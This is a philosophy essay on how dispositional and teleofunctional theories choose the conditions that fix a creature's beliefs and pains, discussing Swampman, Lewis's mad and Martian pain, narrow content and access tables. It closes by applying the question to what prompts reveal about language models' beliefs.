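A creature's past is finite, so that past may fit more than one account of what the creature's parts are for. Frogs snap at small, dark, moving things, which in the places where frogs evolved were mostly flies. They also snap at lead pellets rolled past them. On Millikan's view, a frog that does this is mistaken, because snapping helped its ancestors only when they swallowed food. Karen Neander, another teleofunctionalist, thinks the frog has correctly detected a small, dark, moving thing. They agree about what happened to the frog's ancestors, but not about which description of it matters.

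This resembles the problem of plus and quus, a connection Millikan discussed in 1990. Male hoverflies chase females by turning through an angle that depends on how fast the female's image moves across the eye. There are probably speeds that no male has ever encountered, so a sceptic could suggest that hoverflies follow a rule with an exception for those speeds. Millikan replies that the exception plays no part in explaining why earlier males caught females, so we have no reason to include it in what hoverflies are supposed to do.

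That is a good answer to rules with an arbitrary exception, including quus. It also allows a creature to have functions that go beyond anything its ancestors did, which a list of past responses would not. It helps less with the frog, because neither "food" nor "small, dark, moving thing" contains an arbitrary exception, and both appear in good explanations of how frogs survived.

### Swampman and the brain without a past

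In 1987, Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he is standing nearby. His body is destroyed and, by pure coincidence, the tree turns into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, greets Davidson's friends, goes home and starts writing an article.

The case is easy for a rule based on actual surroundings, because Swampman has a body and a house to go to, and he would do everything that Davidson would have done. But he has no ancestors and hasn't learned anything, so nothing in him has a function and no conditions are normal for him. Davidson concluded that Swampman doesn't recognise anyone, since he has never met these people, and doesn't mean anything by the sounds he makes. Millikan had already said in 1984 that an accidental double of a person would have no beliefs, hopes or fears. She said it would have no heart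 or liver either, because those words also refer to parts with a certain history.

Fred Dretske defended this conclusion by imagining a storm in a junkyard that accidentally assembles a duplicate of his car. His own car's fuel gauge is broken because its pointer is stuck. The pointer in the duplicate doesn't move either, but nobody put it there to show how much fuel is in the tank. We think of it as broken only because it looks like a part that somebody designed.

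A commenter on Schwitzgebel's *David Lewis, Anesthesia by Genocide* (2011), a blog post about materialist theories of pain, is willing to say that two creatures in the same physical state could differ in whether they are in pain. The commenter compares this to species membership, arguing that if a grizzly bear gave birth to a mutant with exactly the constitution of a polar bear, it would not be a polar bear, because its parents were grizzlies.

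David Papineau offered another defence in 2001. He compares teleofunctionalism to the discovery that water is H₂O, which tells us what water actually is, not what we can imagine. He argues that everything with beliefs in the actual world has a history of selection, so the imaginary Swampman is no more a counterexample than an imaginary liquid that looks like water.

Papineau's defence suits someone who wants to know what beliefs are in animals like us. It is less useful if we want a rule for unfamiliar systems, since that requires knowing which features of the familiar ones matter. Every actual believer has both the right history and the right dispositions, so we can't tell from actual cases which one makes it a believer. Swampman is useful because he has the dispositions without the history.

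Dretske's example is convincing about fuel gauges, and perhaps about what Swampman's words refer to, but it is much less convincing about pain. If Swampman puts his hand on a hot stove a minute after leaving the swamp, he will scream and pull it away, and his nerves and brain will do everything Davidson's did when Davidson burned himself. It is very hard to accept that what was in the swamp an hour earlier means he feels no pain, and few people standing beside him would act as if he felt none.

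Unlike Swampman, the isolated brain that Pautz describes has no body, and it has no past either. Tappenden (2016), in *Against Semantic Externalism and Zombies*, discusses a similar brain, which appears by quantum accident and lasts a fraction of a second. He considers a reply that he calls "plugability". If the accidental brain duplicates the brain of someone who thinks about trees, we could swap the two brains and keep the connections the same, and the person would go on talking sensibly about trees. According to this reply, that is enough to show that the accidental brain already had thoughts about trees.

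But an accidental duplicate of Edna's brain might also be a duplicate of Paula's, so we could plug it into either body. Even if it matched only one brain, we would be choosing its connections by looking at somebody else's brain, which might be billions of miles away.

### Population

David Lewis used other members of the creature's population to choose the conditions. In "Mad Pain and Martian Pain" (1980), he wanted to allow for two kinds of unusual pain. His madman feels pain, but moderate exercise on an empty stomach causes it, and it makes him think about mathematics, cross his legs and snap his fingers. He doesn't groan or try to stop it. Lewis's Martian reacts to pain as we do, but has no neurons like ours. When something hurts him, small cavities in his feet inflate.

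A functionalist can account for the Martian, whose inflated cavities play the usual role of pain, but not for the madman. Someone who identifies pain with a certain kind of brain activity can account for the madman but not for the Martian. Lewis combined the two views. Alward (2004), in *Mad, Martian, but not Mad Martian Pain*, sets out the result, which in slightly different words is:

*A state is pain for a population if, with few exceptions, it has the typical causes and effects of pain whenever a member of the population is in it. A creature is in pain if it is in a state that is pain for the appropriate population.*

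The madman is in pain because he is in the state that makes other people groan. The same reasoning covers some people whose behaviour doesn't show their state. Lewis, in *Reduction of Mind*, says that the theory has room for someone who hides his mental states whatever happens, and for an incurable paralytic with "no behavioural dispositions whatever". We only have to know what the paralysed man's state does in people who can move, not what he would do if he could.

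Lewis's appeal to population also gives the right answer about the two vats, because Edna is still human and Paula is still a Pulseling when their brains are out of their bodies. It works less well for super-super-spartans, who never show pain. If we count them as human, their state is pain because of what it does in the rest of us. But if they are a separate species, hardly any member of their population winces or groans, and Lewis would have to rely on internal effects, such as the thought that screaming would disgrace the family.

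### Which population?

Everyone belongs to many populations, so Lewis gave four criteria for choosing the appropriate one:

1. It is the human population, because "pain" is our word.
2. The creature belongs to it.
3. The creature is not exceptional in it.
4. It is a natural kind, such as a species.

The criteria can conflict, and Lewis says which ones outweigh the others in particular cases. Alward takes this to mean that we should choose the population that meets the most criteria. This works for the ordinary Martian and the madman. But for a mad Martian, whose inflated cavities don't have the usual causes and effects, three populations tie with two criteria each. Alward points out that humanity always meets two, since it is a natural kind whoever we are asking about. There is also always a group of creatures unusual in the same way as the one in question.

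Alward considers giving criteria 2 and 4 more weight than 1 and 3, which breaks the tie, but then argues that no such weights can work. If humanity were part of a larger natural kind in which most animals are like the madman, criterion 1 would have to outweigh criterion 3, or we would have no reason to compare him with humans rather than with these animals. But an intelligent robot may be much like others of the same design, which are not a natural kind. Criterion 3 would then have to outweigh criterion 1, or we would have no reason to compare the robot with them rather than with us. Alward concludes that Lewis's view may be beyond saving.

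However, the argument about the robot assumes that criteria 2 and 4 have the same weight. If belonging to a population matters more than its being a natural kind, we can get every verdict that Alward wants. For example, we could give the four criteria 2, 6, 1 and 4 points respectively:

| Creature | Population | Criteria met | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Martian | Martians | 2, 3, 4 | 11 |
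| | Humans | 1, 4 | 6 |
| Madman | Humans | 1, 2, 4 | 12 |
| | Larger kind of animals like him | 2, 3, 4 | 11 |
| | Madmen like him | 2, 3 | 7 |
| Mad Martian | Martians | 2, 4 | 10 |
| | Mad Martians like him | 2, 3 | 7 |
| | Humans | 1, 4 | 6 |
| Robot | Robots of the same design | 2, 3 | 7 |
| | Humans | 1, 4 | 6 |

So Lewis's criteria are consistent with these verdicts, but the only reason to choose these weights is that they produce the verdicts. The criteria also fail if one of the robots is mad, so that the state that makes the others wince makes it snap its fingers. The group of all the robots meets only criterion 2, while the smaller group of robots with the same defect meets criteria 2 and 3. The criteria therefore select the smaller group whatever the weights are, as long as criterion 3 has some weight. This means a mad robot can't be in pain in the way that a madman can, unless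 we count a robot design as a natural kind.

Lewis accepted that his criteria sometimes fail to settle a case. He imagined a small group of people in whom the state that is pain for the rest of us plays the role of thirst, and vice versa. If this swap is hereditary, the group may be a natural kind within humanity. When a person in the group is in the state that is pain for us, humanity meets criteria 1, 2 and 4, while the group meets criteria 2, 3 and 4. Lewis thought that nothing then determines whether that person is in pain or thirsty.

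He also considered a creature that is mad, alien and the only one of its kind. No population could make its state count as pain, and he denied that it could be in pain. The same reasoning applies to the isolated brain, which belongs to no species. We could compare it with humans because they meet criterion 1, but Pautz's complaint about chauvinism applies to that choice.

On the closing page of "Mad Pain and Martian Pain" (reprinted with a postscript in 1983), Lewis insists that pain is a feeling, and that a theory of what makes a state pain is also a theory of how it feels. On his view, these results concern feelings as well as the word "pain", which makes them harder to accept. If nothing determines whether the man with the swapped states is in pain, nothing determines whether he is in agony or just thirsty. It is hard to see how people's indecision about how to use a word could leave open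 what he is feeling.

### Pain that depends on other people

Schwitzgebel's blog post also points out that, by Lewis's criteria, a person's pain can turn into hunger though nothing in his head has changed. Suppose that a madman is in a state that is pain for most people but plays the role of hunger for him and a few others. By Lewis's criteria, he is in pain. To end it, he kills everyone who isn't like him. The state now typically plays the role of hunger in the human population, so he is hungry and no longer in pain. Schwitzgebel calls this "anesthesia by genocide", and notes that the madman could get the same result by having enough children who take after him.

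This violates the principle of mental inertia much more clearly than the two vats did. A wide functionalist can say that Paula's brain is about to stop working in its usual way, but the madman's brain keeps working exactly as before for as long as he lives.

A commenter replies that we can include the dead in the population. If a manufacturer designs a car with seatbelts, builds one prototype without them and then goes bankrupt, the prototype is still an unusual example of the model, even though there are no others. Similarly, the madman would still be an unusual human after killing everyone else. Schwitzgebel answers that this turns Lewis's view into a historical one, on which a person's pain can depend on distant events that have left no trace in her brain. This answer is fair, but a historical view does have the advantage that nobody could stop their own pain by killing everyone else.

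Schwitzgebel thinks materialists have to accept one of three strange conclusions: nobody could have mad pain, no Martian could have pain, or pain depends on facts outside the creature. He doesn't claim to know which is right, but suspects the truth about the mind is bizarre whichever it is.

### Do people share the same states?

Even for ordinary people, Lewis's rule works better for pain than for belief. The same kind of brain activity may well accompany pain in nearly everyone. It is much less likely that everyone who knows that Paris is in France stores this in the same pattern of connections. If they don't, there may be no state that typically plays the role of this belief in the human population.

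In *Reduction of Mind*, Lewis identifies mental states with physical states only within a kind, so pain in humans might be one state and pain in Martians another. He recognises that brains may also vary among humans, depending on how much of our wiring is innate. If they vary too much, the kinds would have to be very small, and if a kind had only one member, we couldn't learn from other members how its state usually behaves.

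He also warns that some variation is only apparent. Two calculators of the same design might each have a switch that determines which of two registers stores the number to carry, with register A selected in one and register B in the other. We could say that different states play the same role in the two machines, but we could equally say that the same state, that of the selected register, plays it in both. Two people who store the same fact in different places might likewise share a state under a more general description.

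It isn't clear how general the description of a state may be. In the silicon version of Edna and Paula, the switch is the presence or absence of pulses. If we describe their states in Lewis's way, as states of whichever pathway the pulses select, we have to include something outside their heads. If we may use any description, we can find one that covers everyone who behaves as if Paris were in France. We would then be choosing the state by what people do, though the population was supposed to help us when someone's behaviour is misleading.

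### Fit

In 1982 Daniel Dennett proposed a rule that uses only facts about the creature itself. A creature's notional world, as he called it, is the environment to which it is best suited as it is now. Biologists who found an animal of unknown origin might work out from its eyes, limbs and habits that it is equipped to catch fish in dark water. Dennett thought we could use the same method to work out how a person takes the world to be. If a woman goes to the fridge when she wants a beer and locks her bicycle outside the shops, she is equipped for a world with beer in the fridge and bicycle thieves in the street, whether or not either is really there.

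Exact duplicates have the same notional world, so this is a proposal about narrow content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* defines this as mental content that does not depend on an individual's environment, and notes that its existence is controversial. On this proposal, Swampman also has beliefs as soon as he exists, because he is as well equipped for Davidson's life as Davidson was.

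One worry is that many different environments might suit a creature equally well. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, gives the example of a thermostat, which has so little structure that someone could use it to control something quite different by changing what it was attached to. He argues that such a switch becomes harder as a system becomes more complex. A creature with many senses and many ways of acting would notice if we changed its surroundings and would adjust, so a complex enough system fits only a narrow range of environments.

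This is plausible for whole animals. Paula has tentacles and eyes that see infra-red light, so she is obviously better suited to Pulse World than to Earth. But between pulses, her brain alone is exactly as well suited to playing the saxophone in Edna's body as to living in Paula's. Fisher's case is far-fetched, but it shows that complexity alone doesn't guarantee a single best environment. The rule also depends on where we draw the system's boundary, because the more of the body we include, the fewer environments the system fits.

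### Stalnaker's objections

Robert Stalnaker criticised notional worlds in "On What's in the Head" (1989). A notional world, as Dennett meant it, can be a nasty place, as long as the creature is prepared to cope with it. It need not be the environment in which the creature would be happiest. Dennett had made this clear in anticipation of a natural first objection, that the best environment for almost anyone has no dangers and unlimited food, and few people believe they live there.

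A more serious problem is that being prepared for something is different from believing in it. A man vaccinated against smallpox as a child is well equipped for a world with smallpox, though he may know that the disease has died out. Conversely, a woman may believe that an asteroid will destroy the Earth tomorrow. Since she can do nothing about it, she is no better equipped for a world in which it happens than for one in which it doesn't.

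We could exclude the vaccination by considering only the parts of a person that represent the world, but we were supposed to use the notional world to find out which parts those are. We could also measure fit by how well the person's actions would satisfy her desires, as Stalnaker does in his definition of belief. The result would then depend on what she wants. If she shuts the door every night, she may be equipped for a world with burglars or for one in which her cat would run away, depending on whether she cares more about keeping her television or her cat.

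Stalnaker doesn't face this problem in the same form, because he doesn't try to derive a person's beliefs from facts about that person alone. According to *Stalnaker against internalism*, a blog post on one of his later books, he holds that even perfect intrinsic and functional duplicates can have different beliefs and desires, depending on what they are causally related to.

More broadly, he complains that philosophers underestimate how hard it is to separate what the environment contributes to a belief from what the person contributes. Twin Earth stories make this look easy because we stipulate that two people share all their intrinsic properties. But we can stipulate this without knowing what those properties are, or whether any of them amounts to a belief minus the environment's contribution.

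He makes this point in reply to Jerry Fodor's suggestion that narrow content is a function from environments to ordinary contents, and illustrates it with the property of being exactly three miles from a burning barn. A man may have this property while his duplicate on another planet lacks it. We can define a function that gives, for every place, whether someone there would have the property. The function is the same for both men, but it doesn't describe anything inside them.

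A list of what a brain would do in every possible setting is informative about that brain, because different brains have different lists, whereas the function for barns is the same for everybody. If Edna forgets a tune, for example, her brain would play something different in a human body, and probably do something different in many other bodies too. But we still can't tell from the list which of its entries give her beliefs.

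## Doing without a privileged set of conditions

A dispositionalist who finds none of these rules convincing may ask why she has to choose conditions at all. The rules all select from the same list, which covers what Edna's brain would do in every possible setting. Perhaps being in a mental state is just having a brain of which a certain complete list is true.

### The whole profile

A list of this kind is a mathematical function that pairs each combination of setting and trigger with a response. Exact duplicates under the same laws have the same function. Between pulses, Edna and Paula are such duplicates, so on this view they are in the same state. We do not need to decide whether the pulses are interference, because the function covers settings both with and without them.

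However, we can't tell from such an inclusive function what any state is about. Suppose a brain can be in either of two states when someone offers its owner an apple, and we consider just two ways of wiring it to an arm, one with the signals swapped relative to the other.

| | First wiring | Second wiring |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 | Reaches for the apple | Pushes it away |
| State 2 | Pushes it away | Reaches for the apple |

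The rows differ, so we can tell the states apart. But swapping the columns turns each row into the other, so we can't say which state is wanting the apple until we decide which wiring is the usual one. Adding more wirings doesn't help if, for each one, we also include the wiring that swaps the two signals. We do learn that the two states lead to opposite movements under either wiring. A profile of a whole brain would contain many such facts about which states resemble or oppose each other, but they might still fit more than one account of what the states are about.

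Defenders of narrow content can accept this, because they don't expect a function alone to determine what a thought is about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stephen White and Jerry Fodor proposed in the 1980s that the narrow content of a thought is a function from contexts to ordinary contents. The word "I" works similarly. Everyone uses it by the same rule, but it refers to whoever says it. A man on Earth called Oscar and his duplicate on Twin Earth share a function when each thinks "water is wet". The function gives a thought about H₂O in Oscar's context and a thought about the other liquid, which Putnam called XYZ, in his duplicate's.

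The context has to include a person's past. If someone moved Oscar to Twin Earth overnight, he would still be thinking about H₂O the next morning, and would mistake the XYZ in the taps for it. So to work out what Oscar thinks from the function, we need to know where he acquired his concept of water as well as where he is. But the function was supposed to let us leave out facts about surroundings and history, and an accidental brain has no past in which it acquired the concept.

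Fodor also recognised that a function from contexts to contents is an odd sort of content. Suppose Lake Superior were full of XYZ. If Oscar and his duplicate each thought "Lake Superior is full of water", Oscar would be wrong and his duplicate right, though their thoughts would have the same narrow content. Narrow content alone therefore isn't enough to make a thought true or false.

One reply adapts an idea that Stalnaker introduced for another purpose. For each context, we ask whether a thought would be true there. An example is Oscar's thought, as he looks at a beaker of clear liquid, that it contains water.

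| What Oscar learned to call "water" | What is in the beaker | Is his thought true? |
|---|---|---|
| XYZ | XYZ | Yes |
| H₂O | H₂O | Yes |
| H₂O | Sulphuric acid | No |

The last column gives truth conditions that Oscar's thought shares with his duplicate's. Roughly, each thought is true if the beaker contains the stuff its thinker has always called water.

However, we can draw up this table only if we know which contexts to include. Oscar must have the same thought in each of them, and Ned Block and Stalnaker argued in 1999 that there is no good way to say what "the same" requires. Suppose a thought is like a sentence written in the brain. If we include every context in which Oscar's brain contains that sentence, we include some in which it means that dogs have fur, and his thought about the beaker will count as true in those contexts if dogs have fur there. If we require the sentence to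 mean what it actually means, we exclude Twin Earth, and his duplicate's thought no longer comes out true. We could require the sentence to have the same narrow content, but narrow content is what we were trying to find. So we again have to choose conditions, this time by deciding what to hold fixed.

Juhani Yli-Vakkuri and John Hawthorne accept that one can define contents that exact duplicates always share, but doubt that such contents are useful. Suppose two duplicates in identical offices each think "I am in room 250", and only one of them is right. They are in the same world, so if their thoughts have the same content, the world alone doesn't determine whether that content is true. We also have to specify the thinker, and similar examples show that we have to specify the time.

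### What a person can use, and when

A profile is more informative if it covers only situations we already understand. Owens thinks this is how we ordinarily talk about people. In his view, when we say what someone believes, wants and fears, we use these descriptions together to characterise a single profile of how she is disposed to act, think and feel, rather than comparing her with a separate stereotype for each belief.

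Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, propose a way to write down part of such a profile. Their first example is the reverse phone book, which lists the usual entries in order of number. Hackers in the early 1980s prized these books because they could look up a number and find out at once whose it was. An ordinary phone book contains the same information, but a hacker would have had to read hundreds of pages to find it.

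Human memory is similar. Jack rarely sees his neighbour, Beatrice Ogden, who lives in apartment 23-H. If someone asks him how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately says that she is the person in 23-H. If someone asks who lives in 23-H, he groans, says he knows this, and can't come up with the name. What Elga and Rayo call an access table pairs each situation, or "elicitation condition", with the information a person can use in it. With a column added for what he would do, Jack's table looks like this:

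| Situation | Information Jack can use | What he does |
|---|---|---|
| Someone asks how he knows Beatrice Ogden | The person in 23-H is Beatrice Ogden | Says she is the person in 23-H |
| He has a letter addressed to her | The person in 23-H is Beatrice Ogden | Takes it to 23-H |
| Someone asks who lives in 23-H | Nothing relevant | Scratches his head |
| He wants to call a greeting through the door of 23-H | Nothing relevant | Greets her without using her name |

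To predict what Jack will do, we find the row for his situation and ask what would satisfy his desires if the information in that row were true. We can't make these predictions from a plain statement about what he believes. If we say he believes that Beatrice Ogden is the person in 23-H, we should expect him to answer both questions, and if we say he doesn't, neither. Even if he acquires the belief only when he hears her name, something about him beforehand must explain why it comes to him so easily. If the explanation is a memory, we still have to specify which questions would bring it back, as the table already does.

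People can also use conflicting information in different situations. Elga and Rayo describe a witness to a crime who confidently picks men with thin, bearded faces out of lineups, but helps a police artist draw a fat man with no beard. She never hesitates, so she isn't unsure whether the criminal had a beard. Saying that she believes both that he did and that he didn't wouldn't distinguish her from a second witness, who picks beardless men and describes a bearded one to the artist. The two witnesses' responses are swapped, like those of the two states of the brain with the apple. But we know what lineups and sketches are, so we can't swap the columns in the witnesses' tables, and each table is informative.

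In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (2021), Elga and Rayo use the same idea to explain how a sensible person can fail to see what follows from things she knows. Suppose we describe her with a single list of how confident she is in each sentence, and write *q*(A) for her confidence in A. It seems irrational to be less confident in a sentence than in another that obviously implies it. If A₁ obviously implies A₂, A₂ obviously implies A₃, and so on, then she should satisfy

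*q*(A₁) ≤ *q*(A₂) ≤ … ≤ *q*(Aₙ).

She would then have to be at least as confident in the last line of a thousand-step proof as in the first, even if she had never seen the proof. Elga and Rayo avoid this by giving each row of an access table its own set of probabilities. They can then require only that the next obvious step becomes available to her as her attention moves along the proof.

The main objection to access tables is that we have to decide how finely to divide the situations. A table with a row for every occasion on which someone might ask Jack something is just a long list of what he would do and explains nothing, but with only one row we are back to saying that he does or doesn't have the information. Elga and Rayo want enough rows to cover as many of his rational dispositions as possible, but few enough to keep the description reasonably systematic. They leave open whether this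 picks out one correct table for each person or a table is just a useful model. In the later paper they add that different theoretical purposes may call for different tables.

This is a reasonable answer for Jack, because we take his body and surroundings for granted in the rows. We assume, for example, that he can hear the question and move his mouth. If we added rows for every body that someone could connect to his brain, we would again be unable to tell what his states are about.

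Elga and Rayo also need a way to get from a table to a belief. They borrow Schwitzgebel's stereotypes and say that Jack has a belief if his table predicts enough of the dispositions that go with it. They reject the simpler suggestion that he believes whatever he can use in at least one situation. Their account brings back the question of how much each situation matters.

### The structure behind the dispositions

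Elga and Rayo don't say what in Jack's brain makes the name hard to find, because they want to allow two aliens with very different brains to have the same information. Other philosophers want to know more about the mechanism. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* contrasts their approach with one that explains limited access by how a thinker processes representations. Wolfgang Schwarz agrees that someone who overlooks an easy checkmate has the relevant information but fails to access it, but he thinks dividing a mind into fragments is a crude simplification.

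If we knew the mechanism, we might identify the mental state with it. A fragile glass has the same silicon bonds in a cupboard, in packing material and in mid-air, so anyone who identifies its fragility with those bonds doesn't have to say which falls count. Similarly, a woman's belief about the beer might be whatever structure in her brain makes her go to the fridge and feel surprised if it is empty. That structure stays the same when a drug paralyses her or surgeons give her an artificial arm. Owens opposes this kind of view but accepts Lynne Rudder Baker's description of it as the standard view in contemporary philosophy of mind.

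We can't tell that a brain structure is a belief about beer just by looking at it. We have to look for whatever makes people act and react in the right ways, so we have to choose what conditions to observe them in. But a defender of the view that mental states are brain structures can reply that we need this causal role only to find the structure. If neuroscientists found the structure responsible for pain in people who groan, they could look for it in a patient who can't move, much as doctors can look for the polio virus in people without symptoms.

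This reply works well for brains like ours, but not for creatures with a different make-up. An eggshell is fragile even though it has no silicon bonds. If we count only the structure we found in humans, no Martian could believe anything. If we count any structure that does the same job, we have to say in which settings it must do that job. A structure in an alien's brain might make the alien reach for apples with one set of connections and push them away with another, so we would again have to choose which connections count.

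Describing the structure in computational terms does not help either. Egan's *In defense of narrow mindedness* argues that computational theories of the mind identify states and processes without relying on what those states represent. If Egan is right, scientists could perhaps find the same computational state in a human and a Martian without first deciding what it represents. But they would still have to decide that before calling it a belief about apples.

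Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, thinks we wouldn't want to reserve the word "belief" for one kind of structure even if we could. Suppose Trina and Jordan both find plaid dungarees hideous. They refuse to wear them, think less of friends who do, and feel revolted at the sight of them. But quite different structures produce these reactions in each of them, so we say that Trina "believes" the dungarees are hideous and that Jordan "schmelieves" it. We would soon want a third word for what they share, because we usually don't know how a new acquaintance's brain works and care mainly about what they will do and feel. Schwitzgebel suggests that this third word would mean what "believe" means now, or should mean.

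A defender could answer that Trina's belief is one structure and Jordan's is another, much as Lewis thought pain might be different states in humans and in Martians. This lets both believe the same thing, but only because both structures play the same role. The role, and the conditions in which a structure has to play it, would then determine which structures are beliefs.

There may also be no single structure to find. As Owens explains, Stephen Stich suggested in 1983 that the mind might keep "two sets of books", with one set of states guiding what we say and another guiding what we do. One of the experiments he cited gave people with insomnia a dummy pill. Those told it would help them sleep took longer than usual to fall asleep, and those told it would make their insomnia worse fell asleep sooner. The experimenters had predicted this because they thought the first group would still feel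 restless despite the pill and conclude that their thoughts must be unusually troubling, while the second would blame the pill and worry less. When asked why they had slept as they did, the participants talked about how troubling their thoughts had been, but denied that the pill had anything to do with it.

The experiment suggests that people can draw a conclusion that affects what they do without being able to report how they reached it. It leaves open the possibility that one structure sometimes guides both speech and action. But if Stich is right about many ordinary beliefs, someone who identifies each belief with a single inner structure may have to say we don't have those beliefs. Owens sees this as a reason to prefer dispositionalism. A woman who says there is beer in the fridge and goes there to get one has both dispositions, whether they come from one structure or two.

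### The ascriber's purposes

Schwitzgebel holds that the right conditions depend on why we are asking. He leaves it to whoever is describing a believer to judge how closely, and in which respects, the believer has to match the stereotype. They also judge which conditions count as normal, and can set a case aside if it is marginal for their purposes or if another generalisation covers it. For instance, we usually say that someone who expects rain will take an umbrella, and ignore people who don't own one, but ignoring them would be a mistake if we were selling umbrellas.

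He gives the example of a girl who, while studying for a test, reads that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620. She remembers the sentence but isn't sure whether the Pilgrims were religious refugees, warriors or Native Americans. If we want to know how she will do in a quiz on dates, we may well say she believes that the Pilgrims landed in 1620. We would be less inclined to say so if we wanted to know whether she would conclude that Europeans landed there that year.

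Our purposes can even affect whether we count people's surroundings when we say what they believe. Schwitzgebel imagines that the man from Earth and his duplicate on Twin Earth are both engineers on a large water-treatment project, and that they miraculously change places. If the Earthling's colleagues wonder whether the new man can carry on with the work, it seems right to reassure them that his opinions about water treatment are exactly the same. In another conversation, we might say that the two men have never shared a belief about water, since only one of them had come across any before the swap.

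Interpretivists, such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, connect belief with ascription even more closely. They hold that to believe something is to be properly interpretable as believing it, given one's behaviour and surroundings. The word "properly" matters because an interpreter could attribute almost anything to the brain with the apple by choosing a suitable wiring. An interpretivist therefore has to explain what makes one interpretation better than another, and the fact that people interpret each other doesn't settle that.

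The strongest objection to relying on purposes comes from pain. Suppose a surgeon has given a patient curare but no anaesthetic. He needs her to lie still, so when planning the operation he may reasonably treat her paralysis as normal. A relative who wants to know whether she is suffering will ask what she would do without the drug. Whether she is in pain does not depend on the surgeon's purposes.

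Schwitzgebel has a good reply to the corresponding objection about belief. He says that our purposes change the best way to describe the girl's mental state, but not the state itself. Once we have said what she would answer, imagine and conclude, we have described her state completely, and people with different purposes can agree on that description.

We can try the same reply for the patient. She would groan without the curare, she lies still with it, and she would do something else if surgeons crossed her nerves. The surgeon and the relative can agree about all of this, but the relative still wants to know whether it hurts. Adding to the list that she feels pain would answer the question, but we would then be stating a fact about her experience rather than deriving it from her dispositions.

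The objection isn't aimed at Schwitzgebel, who doesn't offer a dispositional account of pain. But his account of belief includes dispositions to have experiences, so it also depends partly on what a person feels. He considers someone who behaves as if dungarees are hideous but feels inner delight whenever she sees them, and thinks that most of us would be much less willing to say she believes they are hideous. If we can't choose her feelings to suit our purposes, then we can't choose everything that matters to her belief.

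But the damage to accounts of belief is limited. As with the vase, two people who agree about everything the girl would say, do and feel can disagree only about how to use a word, in this case "believe". A purely behavioural account of belief could also accept this, and Schwitzgebel has no strong objection to defending one on practical grounds.

The objection is much more serious for accounts of feeling. It means we can't use our purposes to decide whether someone is in pain. The whole profile doesn't help either, because it covers every wiring, and it fits pain under some wirings and something else under others. An inner structure is a more plausible candidate, because its presence doesn't depend on what anyone wants to know. On Pautz's internal grounding view, for example, brain activity determines what an experience represents, so we don't have to choose a body. But to apply a theory like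 this to an octopus, we would have to know which of its structures matter. We can't settle that by convention, because whether its injuries hurt doesn't depend on what we agree to say.

### When there is no fact of the matter

If several choices of conditions are equally good and they give different answers, there may be no fact about which answer is right. On one precise version of this view, a claim is definitely true if it is true on every acceptable choice, definitely false if it is false on every acceptable choice, and otherwise indeterminate. For example, suppose that any share of falls on stone between 30% and 70% is acceptable for the vase that breaks in 90% of falls on stone and 10% of falls on carpet. The vase then breaks in between 34% and 66% of all falls, depending on the share chosen. If a fragile thing has to break in at least half of its falls, it is indeterminate whether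 the vase is fragile, but if 30% is enough, the vase is definitely fragile.

Indeterminacy differs from ignorance, since we could know exactly how often the vase breaks on each floor and still have no answer. Schwitzgebel takes this view of people he describes as in between believing and not believing something. In one of his examples, Geraldine's teenage son, Adam, smokes marijuana. Over lunch, she criticises a friend's parenting because his daughter uses drugs, and sincerely denies that Adam has any such problem. When Adam comes home late with bloodshot eyes, she is afraid and sees through his excuses. In one mood she would tell her therapist that he smokes, and in another she would sincerely take it back.

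Schwitzgebel thinks there is no further fact about what Geraldine really believes, as with Ellen's belief about Spanish nouns. One might say that Geraldine's belief changes from one situation to the next, but he asks what she would then believe while busy with a client's account and not thinking about Adam. She also differs from someone who is 60% sure that a coin will land heads, because she is quite confident in each situation, though about opposite things.

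Many cases like this are ordinary. Schwitzgebel describes gradually forgetting the phone number of an apartment he used to live in. At first he could recite it easily, then only with effort, and later only with a prompt. Eventually he may only be able to pick it out of a list, and later he may not be able to do even that. There need not be a particular day when he stops knowing the number. Jack, who can't recall his neighbour's name but could give her apartment number, is in a similar position.

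Such cases have to be exceptions, though. Schwitzgebel points out that if most people were like Geraldine, it would hardly be useful to talk about beliefs. If we know a few of someone's dispositions, we can usually predict the others. For example, people who go to the fridge for a beer are generally also surprised to find none.

This indeterminacy is moderate, because we know which conditions to consider. Geraldine has a human body and an ordinary life, so we can say what she would do at lunch and when Adam comes home. There is no simple answer because her reactions are mixed. The isolated brain's reactions need not be. With one set of connections, it might behave exactly like someone who believes that there is a tomato in front of her, and with another, exactly like someone who believes something quite different. If nothing makes one set of connections the right one, there is no fact about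 which of these things it believes, however well it fits each stereotype.

That conclusion may be acceptable for the beliefs of a brain that has never had a body, but it is harder to accept for feelings. Some feelings are borderline, as when an ache fades so gradually that there is no exact moment at which it stops being a pain. But partway through, the person still has a definite, very faint sensation, and we are just unsure what to call it. If the choice of connections determined what the isolated brain felt, and nothing determined the choice, there might be no fact about whether it was in agony or enjoying itself.

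## Which prompts fix what a language model believes

Nobody can connect Edna's brain to Paula's body to see what it would do, but anyone can make a similar change in seconds with a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Training gives a model a fixed set of numbers, its weights, which determine how likely it is to continue a text in one way rather than another. The prompt is the text it has to continue, which includes the user's question and often instructions the user can't see, such as a role to play. A model with the same weights may play chess under one prompt and write poetry under another, and other software can give it a memory or run the code it writes. If the weights correspond to the brain, the prompt and the other software correspond to the setting.

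If a model has just told us its favourite colour, we can find out what it might have said about food by asking in a new conversation. Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues that whatever it says then is something it might have said if we had asked about food the first time. Models usually choose words partly at random, so we may have to ask many times and count the answers. A setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is. If the weights give "yes" a 70% chance and "no" a 30% chance, the model says "yes" 70% of the time at a temperature of 1, and always at a temperature of 0. Beckers treats different temperature settings as effectively different models.

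With this method, we can find out what a model would say to any prompt, but not which prompts show what it believes. Most models will say that the Earth is flat if we ask them to play someone who thinks so, and we wouldn't take that as evidence that they believe it. But we can't ignore everything a model says in a role, because being a helpful assistant is a role too.

### Agents with a memory and chatbots without one

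Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, apply dispositionalism to language agents, which combine a language model with software that stores observations and plans. They call a dispositional account narrow if it leaves out dispositions to have conscious experiences, as Stalnaker's does, and wide if it includes them, as Schwitzgebel's does. (This use of "wide" has nothing to do with wide functionalism.)

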